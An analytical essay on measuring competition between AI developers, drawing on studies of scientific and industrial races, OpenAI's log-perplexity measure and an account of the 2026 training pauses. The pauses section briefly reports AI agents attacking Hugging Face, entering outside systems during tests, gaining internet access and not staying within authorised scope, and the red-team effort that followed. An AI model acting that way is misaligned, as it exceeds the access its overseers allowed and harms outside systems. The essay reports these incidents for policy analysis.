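Mowshowitz writes that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow its pace only if the whole industry does. This is his paraphrase, not the company's wording. If it is accurate, Anthropic is willing to act alone on a precaution that delays it little, but not on the one that delays it most. One would expect this from a company that is racing, and it is stronger evidence of racing than any number of references to fierce competition.

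Shareholder pressure is a less obvious explanation for this than it would be at most companies. Anthropic created a special share that gives its founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects most of the directors. Investors who wanted the company to go faster would find it hard to make it do so, although they could sell their shares or refuse to buy more.

Analysts should compare each of these policies with the same company's earlier versions rather than count competitor clauses across the industry. A developer that has never promised any safeguards doesn't need a clause that lets it relax them, so a simple count would make it look less affected by its rivals than OpenAI or Anthropic.

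## Telling a race from a technology that is advancing fast

AI developers release better models every few months and spend heavily on data centres, and new companies keep joining them. An intense race would produce all of this, but so would a technology in which progress comes easily. Richardson could not separate reaction to rivals from internal growth in the arms budgets of 1908–14, and anyone who looks only at the speed of AI progress has the same problem.

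Suppose two companies each release a model every six months. Then a new chip makes progress much easier, which leads six more companies to enter, and all eight release a model every two months. If the chip would have let a company with no competitors release that often, competition added nothing to the pace. But an analyst who compared the two periods might conclude that competition had tripled it, because each company released three times as often once there were four times as many companies.

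The quality of the work can help distinguish a race from a problem that has become easier to solve. When a problem gets easier, people can finish sooner without doing worse work. When it gets harder, they may do worse work, but they usually take longer. If people finish sooner and also do worse work, a race is a more likely explanation than a change in the problem's difficulty.

### Scientists who race to publish

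In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) looked for this combination in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Two teams sometimes work on the same protein without knowing how far along the other is, and the first to publish gets more of the credit.

In their model, a scientist chooses how long to work on a project, m. Quality, Q(m), rises with time, but by less and less. The project's potential, P, is the credit that a perfect version would bring, so the finished work is worth P × Q(m). She should stop when another day would improve the work by the same percentage that waiting costs her, which gives

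Q′(m) / Q(m) = r + s.

Here Q′(m) is the rate at which quality is still rising, r is the rate at which credit loses value by arriving later, and s is the expected loss from giving a rival more time to publish first. P does not appear because it multiplies the gain from better work and the loss from waiting equally. A scientist with no rival has an s of zero, and would therefore spend as long on a famous protein as on an obscure one. In the model, a valuable project makes people hurry only because it attracts rivals, but a real company might hurry on one even without rivals, by hiring more people.

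Suppose impatience is 10 per cent a year and each year of work closes 63 per cent of the remaining gap to perfect quality. A scientist with no rival stops after 2.4 years, at 91 per cent of perfect quality. Now suppose a rival is certainly working on the same protein and started at some unknown time within two years of her start. *Scooped!* (2025), a companion paper by Hill and Stein, found that teams that lost such races received 21 per cent fewer citations. If credit falls by the same proportion, s is about 6 per cent a year, and she stops after 2.0 years, at 86 per cent.

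Hill and Stein tested the model with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures uploaded by scientists. They measured the time from the day a team exposed its protein crystal to X-rays to the day it uploaded the finished structure. This leaves out growing the crystal, which can be the longest step. They counted two teams as racing if the second uploaded a structure of the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public.

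Hill and Stein measured quality by combining the sharpness of the X-ray data, how well the proposed structure fitted data that the scientists had set aside, and how many of its angles were physically unlikely. The archive calculates or checks these figures, so scientists cannot distort them. Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential by predicting how often other papers would cite it, using only facts known beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein. These predictions were rough, explaining about 18 per cent of the variation in citation rank.

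Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, on a base of about 6 per cent. The table converts the paper's other estimates, for 16,215 structures from university and company laboratories, into the same comparison.

| High-potential proteins compared with low-potential ones | Time to completion | Quality, in standard deviations |
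|---|---|---|
| Allowing only for the year | 2.4 months shorter | 0.67 lower |
| Also allowing for the protein's size | 2.3 months shorter | 0.61 lower |
| Within the same laboratory head's projects | 1.5 months shorter, could be chance | 0.49 lower |
| Allowing for both | 1.3 months shorter, could be chance | 0.45 lower |

A fall of 0.67 standard deviations would take an average structure down to about the bottom quarter. Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, shrinks the estimate by only about a tenth, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise mainly because important proteins are harder to work on. About three quarters of the gap remains when comparing projects run by the same person, so a preference for fashionable proteins among careless scientists could explain about a quarter of it.

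A stronger check uses scientists who had less reason to race. Publicly funded structural genomics groups aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and they published papers on 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other scientists. Quality fell less steeply with potential for these groups than for other scientists, whereas it should have fallen equally steeply if important proteins were just harder. The groups also spent slightly longer on their high-potential proteins, while other scientists spent less time on theirs.

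Yet the structural genomics groups took only 0.6 years on average from X-ray data to upload, compared with 1.7 years for the others, partly because they often didn't write a paper. Anyone judging by speed alone would have wrongly concluded that the structural genomics groups were racing harder.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who believed a project was very competitive chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Random assignment rules out project difficulty as the explanation, though researchers may act differently in the laboratory than they do in a survey.

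Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by working out the same protein structures again, which usually required a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 each. An AI developer can also repair a rushed model after release, but that doesn't undo harm the model has already done.

### Drug companies and disk drives

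Few industries have an archive with quality scores for everyone's work, so most research on races between companies looks for signs in their investments or inventions that they are reacting to each other. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) used internal records from 10 large drug companies, broken down by research programme. The breakdown matters because a discovery about heart disease, for example, may lead all 10 companies to expand their heart research in the same year. Their budgets would rise together even if each company ignored the others.

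After Cockburn and Henderson accounted for changes in technological opportunity, they found that different companies' investments were only weakly correlated. This is evidence against a simple race in which each company matches its rivals' spending. Companies might still be responding strategically, because one company's investment could make some rivals hurry and others give up, leaving an average response close to zero.

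Economic theory doesn't settle how companies will respond to being ahead or behind. In many older models of research races, a company's past work has no effect on its present chance of success, so its position gives it no reason to change its effort. Doraszelski (2003) let knowledge build up over time in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* and found that, under some conditions, the company that is behind tries to catch up.

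The makers of computer disk drives seem to have behaved this way. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that companies trailing the leader innovated more, even after he controlled for technological opportunity and access to finance. The pattern was weaker where rivals' moves should matter less, for instance among companies that made drives for their own use. A technology that was merely ripe for advances would not obviously produce that difference. Hill and Stein's comparison with the structural genomics groups works the same way.

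But a leader may also innovate less because a new product would take sales from its old one. The economist Igami estimated a model of the disk-drive industry between 1981 and 1998 that separated this motive from the wish to enter before rivals and from differences in cost. Established companies' reluctance to compete with their own products explained at least 51 per cent of the gap in the timing of innovation between them and newcomers. A follower may therefore seem to be racing to catch up partly because the leader is in no hurry.

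Companies also learn from each other. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen tried to separate learning from rivalry. They measured how close American companies were in the technologies they patented and in the markets where they sold. IBM and Intel, for example, patented in similar fields but sold mostly different products. A company's research should help companies that are close to it only in technology, because they can learn from it, and hurt those that are close only in their markets, by taking their customers. They found both effects, and the benefit from learning was larger. When an AI developer speeds up after another's breakthrough, it may therefore have learned something useful rather than be responding to a threat.

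### Three tests for AI developers

These studies suggest questions that could separate a race between AI developers from a ripe technology. Some of the necessary data already exist.

| Question | Answer in a race | Answer if the technology is only ripe | Existing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a developer change course after a rival's surprise? | Yes, even if the rival's methods stay secret | Only if it learned something useful | Epoch AI's scores and release dates, revised spending plans |
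| Does care fall most where rivals are closest? | Yes | No | Published testing times, system cards, Epoch AI's scores |
| Does speed persist when a close rival drops out? | No | Yes | Release dates, any regular figures on the use of computing power |

A surprise is the difference between a rival's result and the result that was expected. If the trend pointed to a record of 150 on Epoch AI's index and a rival's model scored 155, the surprise is 5 points. An analyst could check whether larger surprises lead other developers to depart further from their usual schedules.

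A surprise release is most useful for telling a race from fast technical progress when it teaches rivals little. DeepSeek let anyone download and study R1, so a developer that sped up afterwards might have been using what it had learned. Google did not make Gemini 3 Pro available to download, which makes OpenAI's "code red" better evidence of rivalry. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* also describes GPT-5.2 as a quick response to Google. But even when a developer keeps its methods secret, a high score shows rivals that such a model is possible.

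An analyst could test whether developers take less care when rivals are closest by comparing several releases from the same developer, as Hill and Stein compared projects under the same laboratory head. Epoch AI's scores show how close the nearest rival was at each release, and miclchen's compilation gives some testing times. But the compilation covers only ten models from two companies, while Hill and Stein had more than 16,000 structures.

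Comparing products from the same developer would add cases. A developer may have close rivals in coding assistants and hardly any in, say, speech transcription, and its system cards may show how thoroughly it tested each product. A coding assistant that can act on its own is probably more dangerous than a transcription tool, so it should get more testing. If it got less, that would be strong evidence that competition was making the developer less careful.

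University and non-profit groups that train language models could serve as a comparison group, as the structural genomics groups did, because they have fewer customers to lose. Their models are usually well behind the frontier and need fewer tests for dangerous abilities, so the amount of testing they do can't be compared directly with that of frontier developers. But an analyst could still check whether they test less when someone else is about to publish a similar model.

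The result of the last test depends on who drops out, because a leader may respond only to the team in second place, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic as pivotal and argues that Meta has never produced a leading general-purpose model. If that is right, Meta could drop out of even a fierce race without causing the others to slow down.

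The reason a developer drops out also matters. If it stops because it has discovered a danger, its rivals may slow down for fear of the same danger, and an analyst could mistake their caution for the end of a race. A departure for an unrelated reason, such as a lawsuit or a fire in a data centre, would avoid this problem. The rivals' response might also take months to affect release dates, because they would probably finish the models they were already training. Regular figures on how much computing power goes to research, like those Anthropic has promised, could reveal the response sooner.

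### OpenAI's measure of pace

An analyst who wants to allow for technological opportunity needs a good measure of technical progress. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed log-perplexity as such a measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published the company's own figures for it. Log-perplexity is a model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a short piece of text such as a word or part of one.

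The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. If it gave three correct tokens probabilities of 50, 25 and 50 per cent, its errors are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69, and its log-perplexity is their average, 0.92. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100 per cent would score zero.

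OpenAI applies this measure to its base models, which have been through only pretraining. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Mowshowitz points out that the score then changed little until GPT-5.2, which came almost three years after GPT-4, and fell steeply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. OpenAI reports a score of about 0.76 for the model that began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. These scores mean that GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40 per cent, and the later model about 47 per cent.

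Some of any text is unpredictable, so a model's score cannot fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the lowest possible score is 0.3, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed a quarter of the avoidable error, and if it is 0.6, the fall removed almost half. Pachocki expects progress on the measure to look slower as models approach the limit, even though each small gain will then mean a larger improvement in ability. A flattening curve would therefore not show that a race had become less intense.

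OpenAI attributes the acceleration of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to AI taking over research work, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. In this explanation, OpenAI doesn't mention competitors or say why it invested so much, and rivalry could be one reason.

### Objections to the series

A model's average error per token depends partly on how its developer cuts text into tokens. Suppose an old scheme cuts a passage into 1,000 tokens and a model's average error is 0.91, for a total of 910. A new scheme with longer tokens cuts the same passage into 900. A model that predicts the passage equally well still has a total error of 910, but its average rises to 1.01, so it looks worse.

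Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it didn't, the flat stretch in the chart could be partly artificial and hide real progress in 2024. Dividing the total error by the length of the text in bytes avoids this problem. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has said companies may need to report scores that way.

Microsoft could already compare its models directly with OpenAI's because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If every developer published comparable scores and the date on which it finished training each model, outsiders could see how close rivals were before the models were released. Pachocki accepts that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer view of its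 position, so companies that are racing hard have a reason not to publish theirs.

The test data are a further weakness. OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI admits that the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but thinks possible. If a developer trained its next model on much more code, the model might also improve more on this test than at anything else.

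Log-perplexity's most important omission is everything that happens after pretraining. Reasoning makes models far more capable but does not lower their log-perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges in the list of limits reprinted in Mint's *Explained*. He wants developers to agree on a score they will not go below until they can monitor AI better, though PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he proposed no first limit or date. He would base the limit on other measurements too. If it used log-perplexity alone, a developer could stop just short of it and put all its effort into reasoning, which would keep improving its models without changing their score.

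### Two accelerations, two years apart

On Epoch AI's index, which scores finished models, the acceleration began much earlier, in about April 2024, when the yearly gain nearly doubled to about 15 points. OpenAI's log-perplexity barely moved for most of that faster period, then fell steeply in 2026. The index shows no clear matching speedup, since Epoch AI estimates that it rose about 14 points a year over the whole period from September 2024 to September 2026.

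Both measures can be right, because they cover different stages of development. Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's progress came mostly from what it did after pretraining, and in 2026 pretraining began to improve quickly again. An analyst who used either measure as an indicator of racing would therefore date the start of a more intense race to 2024 or 2026, depending on the measure.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the flat stretch to a shortage of chips and the discovery of ways to improve models with less computing power. An analyst at Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A pretraining run large enough to continue the old trend would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and perhaps half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. GPT-5's pretraining used less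 computing power than GPT-4.5's.

Neither the shortage nor the cheaper methods imply that rivalry had weakened. OpenAI declared its "code red" in December 2025, at the end of the flat stretch, when its models' log-perplexity was still close to GPT-4's. Competition may even have helped keep the curve flat by encouraging OpenAI to take quick gains from reasoning instead of waiting for a larger pretraining run.

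### How rivalry pays for opportunity

Much of what made fast growth in AI possible existed before the current race. Second Thoughts points out that factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, and that vast amounts of text were already in digital form. It says the world's supply of computing power for AI has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, which would mean it doubled about every five months. Companies could not have expanded so quickly if they had needed to build a chip industry first.

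But competition may have increased what companies were willing to spend on chips. OpenAI spent more than $19 billion on research and development in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026) describes the company's total costs as reflecting the growing price of protecting its lead. That is a journalist's interpretation, but if it is even partly right, competition led OpenAI to pay for some of the computing power that it now credits for its faster progress.

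In Hill and Stein's model, promising projects attract more scientists, who then hurry because they face more competition. AI may add a feedback loop, in which better models attract competitors and investment, the investment pays for chips, and the chips make the next improvement easier. An estimate of racing that subtracts the effect of computing power as a purely technical factor would therefore leave out part of the race, but one that doesn't subtract it would include some progress that would have happened anyway.

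How much of the pace we attribute to rivalry depends on when we imagine the rivalry ending. Suppose AI is improving by 14 points a year. If rivalry ended today, developers would keep the chips they had already bought and might improve by 12 points over the next year, so rivalry would account for 2 points. If there had been no rivalry since 2022, they might have a tenth of the chips and improve by only 6 points a year, so rivalry would account for 8.

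The smaller figure is the better estimate of what an agreement between developers would achieve in its first year, because the agreement could not undo past investment. Its effect would grow if developers then ordered fewer chips. If the agreement only delayed releases and left chip orders in place, its effect might never reach the larger figure.

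## Combining the indicators, and a test on the pauses of 2026

Rivalry, cheaper chips and ordinary ambition can all change the same indicator, so analysts may hope to tell these causes apart by combining several indicators. The simplest way to do this is a dashboard, which shows each indicator separately and leaves readers to weigh them. A dashboard can include events, such as a cancelled release, as well as figures. But two people can read the same dashboard and disagree about whether the race has intensified.

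### From a dashboard to a single number

A weighted index combines the indicators into one number by taking a weighted average of their scores. To calculate the scores, the analyst first has to put days, dollars and percentages on a common scale. The usual way is to subtract an indicator's average from its current value and divide the result by its standard deviation, which measures how much it normally varies. If outside testing has lasted 15 working days on average, with a standard deviation of 5, a testing window of 10 days is one standard deviation below average. Shorter testing suggests a more intense race, so the analyst reverses the sign and scores it +1.

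The figures in this example are invented.

| Invented indicator | Average | Standard deviation | First half of year | Second half of year | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days between record-setting models | 60 | 10 | 60 | 50 | +1.0 |
| Yearly growth of capital spending | 60% | 20 points | 60% | 90% | +1.5 |
| Working days of outside testing | 15 | 5 | 10 | 15 | −1.0 |
| Safety's share of research computing | 6% | 1 point | 6% | 7% | −1.0 |

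With equal weights, the index rises by (1 + 1.5 − 1 − 1)/4, or about 0.13, so the race seems to have intensified. Another analyst might count testing and safety computing double, because better technology can easily speed up records and raise spending without any rivalry. The index then falls by 0.25, and the race seems to have eased. Both weightings are defensible. The index falls whenever testing and safety computing count more than 1.25 times as much as the other two indicators, and nobody knows the right ratio that precisely.

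A statistical model can take the weights from the data instead. It assumes that one hidden factor, F, drives all the indicators, so that each indicator's score in a given period is

score = λ × F + error,

where λ, the loading, is how strongly that indicator follows the factor. If the errors are unrelated and F has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two indicators' scores equals the product of their loadings. Suppose three indicators have correlations of 0.48 (first and second), 0.40 (first and third) and 0.30 (second and third). Only loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 fit, apart from the same three with their signs reversed, so the model relies most on the first indicator.

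The model captures whatever makes the indicators move together, which may not be rivalry. Cheaper chips could both raise capital spending and shorten the time between records. The model would then give both indicators high loadings, and an analyst might label the result "race intensity". Testing time might be a more valid sign of racing but get a low loading because it moved separately from the other indicators.

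### Few periods, missing figures and uncertain signs

A model of this kind needs data from many periods, and there have been only about 16 quarters since ChatGPT's release. If two indicators have a correlation of 0.4 over 16 quarters, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.1 to 0.75. The loadings depend on these correlations, so they would be at least as uncertain.

Missing figures can turn a fall in the index into a rise. Suppose the developers in the invented example stop publishing testing times in the second half of the year. If the analyst drops testing from the index but still counts safety computing double, the fall of 0.25 becomes a rise of about 0.13. The developers would seem to be racing harder because they had stopped reporting an improvement. In practice, a company is more likely to stop reporting when its figures get worse, which would make the index understate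 how hard it is racing.

An index also needs a plus or minus sign for every indicator, and for some the right sign is unclear. Rivalry can raise or lower security spending, for example. Leaving such an indicator out loses information, but including it with the wrong sign counts evidence of a race as evidence against one.

Countries are also hard to compare on a single index. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China on wide use of cheaper ones. An index of frontier releases would miss much of China's effort, and an index of AI use in factories and hospitals would miss much of America's. Analysts should therefore keep separate dashboards for the two countries, and for companies, until they have enough data to justify a single number.

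### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, two leading developers said they were slowing down, which provides a test of such a dashboard. If the indicators work, some of them should have shown the slowdown.

OpenAI announced the first slowdown on 18 August, five weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that follows pretraining, for models it was preparing to release. It had also shifted resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

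| Date in 2026 | What the developer did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability |
| August | Anthropic paused riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had entered outside systems during tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
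| Late September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November | Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until January | Security of the model's weights, and alignment |

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. OpenAI confirmed on 23 October that its September pause had ended, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had sent teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems, and fixed the flaws they found. The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

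Anthropic first disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* described it as a pause of more than a month in training. But Amodei later said that training was originally due to start in November. If both accounts concern the same model, training had not yet begun when the prospectus came out, and Anthropic had postponed it rather than stopped it.

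Public calls for restraint came between these decisions. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies admit independent evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Business Standard reported support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, but only Altman made a firm commitment in his reply, promising to admit evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold what they developed.

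Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Press accounts describe a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, none of which by itself limits how fast a company develops AI.

### What kept going

Releases continued throughout. NDTV cites a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September. NDTV puts American launches that month at 10 to 12 or more from five large developers, but it gives no source and includes variants and updates. That is at least two launches per American company and 1.6 per Chinese company, although China has the higher total. These figures can't show whether releases had slowed without counts for earlier months made the same way.

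Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 on 17 November. By then, Fable 5.2 had outscored GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had outscored it on a general index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), though the article is a repost and the site is a weak source.

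| Indicator | July to November 2026 | Slowdown visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Training schedules | Two pauses at OpenAI, a delayed start at Anthropic | Yes |
| Planned releases | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Yes |
| Staff | Anthropic moved capability researchers to safety work | Yes, at one company |
| Release counts | Launches continued in both countries | No |
| Closeness of rivals | Top three developers within five points on one index | No |
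| Capital spending | Up 84% in a year at the four biggest spenders | No |
| Rate of progress | Roughly doubled at Anthropic, by METR's estimate | No |
| Outside testing time | No comparable series | Unknown |

The index in the fifth row comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gave Fable 5.2 a score of 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 60. METR's estimate, published on 5 November after its staff had worked inside Anthropic, covers well-specified tasks and ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speedup to Anthropic's own use of AI. This speedup would then reflect a change in technical opportunity more than in rivalry.

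Every "yes" in the table depends on what a company disclosed or what someone leaked. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Its writer still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

The release counts could not yet have shown most of the slowdown. A model that misses its training slot in November may reach the public months late, but the models launched that autumn were already far along in development. The exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out on 15 October, it would have split that period into gaps of 42 and 33 days. But a 75-day gap would have looked unremarkable to anyone who hadn't heard about the shelved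 model.

A company can also withhold a model without slowing its research. An opinion article in Observer recommends that companies keep advancing frontier AI but take longer to release models. If they all did so, release dates would suggest a slowdown even though research inside the companies had not slowed.

### Incidents, regulation or less rivalry

Incidents explain OpenAI's pauses best. The September pause began on the day of the escape and ended once the company had made its repairs. This timing does not suggest that OpenAI had become less worried about competitors. It released GPT-6.2 eight days after Anthropic released its new model, though it must have been developing GPT-6.2 for much longer.

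Anthropic's delay needs another explanation, because Amodei said no incident or credible threat of one had caused it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI estimates progress of 14 points a year on its index, so six weeks is worth about 1.6 points. In June, Anthropic's best model was 0.3 points behind OpenAI's. A company that gives up that much time when its rivals don't shows less race intensity than one that refuses to delay for any reason.

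But the delay may set Anthropic back less than it seems. Its smaller research projects continue, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) says they will make up part of the lost time. Better protection against theft also preserves Anthropic's lead. Anthropic is short of chips, and postponing a huge training run could free some for customers.

The staff transfers are harder to explain as a commercial choice. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Unlike the August transfer of product engineers, these take people from capability research, which should slow the next model.

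No law required any of these pauses. The accord and the Federal Trade Commission's formal demand for information from Anthropic, which The Indian Express dates to October, both came after the first pause. Companies may still have slowed down to head off stricter rules or to shape them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of principles he wants in federal law. A developer that expects to follow a rule anyway gains if the law makes its rivals follow it too.

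A race can intensify even when a developer pauses after an incident, because the incident also changes what the developer would do without rivals. Suppose a developer would test a model for eight weeks if it had no competitors, but competition cuts this to four. After an alarming incident, it would test for 20 weeks if it had no competitors, but competition cuts this to eight. Its testing time has doubled, which looks like a slowdown, but the number of weeks lost to competition has tripled from four to 12. Nobody knows how long OpenAI would have paused in September without competition from Anthropic and Google.

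### Would American restraint slow China too?

Trump's main objection to slowing down was that China would get ahead. An article in ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers would slow down too if American companies did, because they rely on American progress. They train on the output of American models (distillation) and copy techniques that American companies have already shown to work.

The argument rests on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The measured gap is about seven months, and the institute estimates that distillation accounts for roughly 6.5 months of the difference. If American companies held back each model for six months, Chinese developers would have six months' less material to learn from.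 If that slowed them by the full six months, the gap between public releases would stay at seven months. If it slowed them by only two, the gap would shrink to three.

ChinaTalk's writer accepts that evidence on distillation is scarce and that estimates vary. The help Chinese developers get from it may also be ending already. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the safeguards last, Chinese developers will depend less on new American models, and an American slowdown would slow them less. Even on ChinaTalk's account, the United States would lose part of its lead if it limited computing power rather than delaying releases.

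The events of 2026 do not test the claim, because the pauses lasted days or weeks and American companies kept releasing models that others could learn from. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times treated Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. That response does not suggest that Beijing would show restraint in return.

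If Chinese releases slowed after a long American pause, Chinese developers might have been trying as hard as ever but had less to copy. A regression would still give a positive reaction coefficient, which analysts could easily misread as a sign that Chinese developers had relaxed because their rivals had.

### Reporting laws as a source of data

Companies volunteered most of the evidence on the pauses, and they could stop providing it. Several laws and codes now require developers to report on safety, but these rules were not designed to measure racing.

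| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, notice of critical incidents to the state, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Days of testing, computing power for safety, and dates when training starts and ends |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published framework and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours | The same figures |
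| Illinois's audit requirement | Checks by independent auditors | Whether a rival influenced the company's decisions |
| EU code of practice | A safety report to the EU's AI Office for each covered model, notice of serious incidents, and outside evaluation in many cases | Publication of the full reports, and companies that don't sign |

Incident reports may be the most useful of these for studying a race, because analysts can compare their dates with those of rivals' launches. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, which could lead to more insider testimony. But California and the AI Office receive much of the most detailed material in confidence, so outsiders would depend on whatever summaries officials publish.

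The documents may not describe what a company does. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He doubts that the law could stop a determined company from gaming a risk report, and he thinks audits may have little force. A well-written document would be less likely to satisfy auditors who can read internal schedules than officials who see only the document.

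The largest gap concerns work inside companies before release. Fist, Khan and colleagues find in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI companies aren't required to disclose most information about how they automate their own research. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, would require companies to report confidentially on the risks of internal use and to report incidents within 72 hours. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about their progress in automating research, but don't recommend making this mandatory.

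Amodei's proposed law would go further by requiring one risk assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model and another when it starts using the model internally. It would also require a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait. To enforce it, a regulator would have to know when each model finished training. That is also the date outsiders most need to tell whether a developer has sped up its research or shortened its checks.

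Even those records would not have confirmed Anthropic's delay, because they would have shown that pretraining began in January but not that the company had planned it for November. To confirm the delay, a regulator would have needed to receive the original training schedule before the company changed it, and then the new schedule with the reason for the change.
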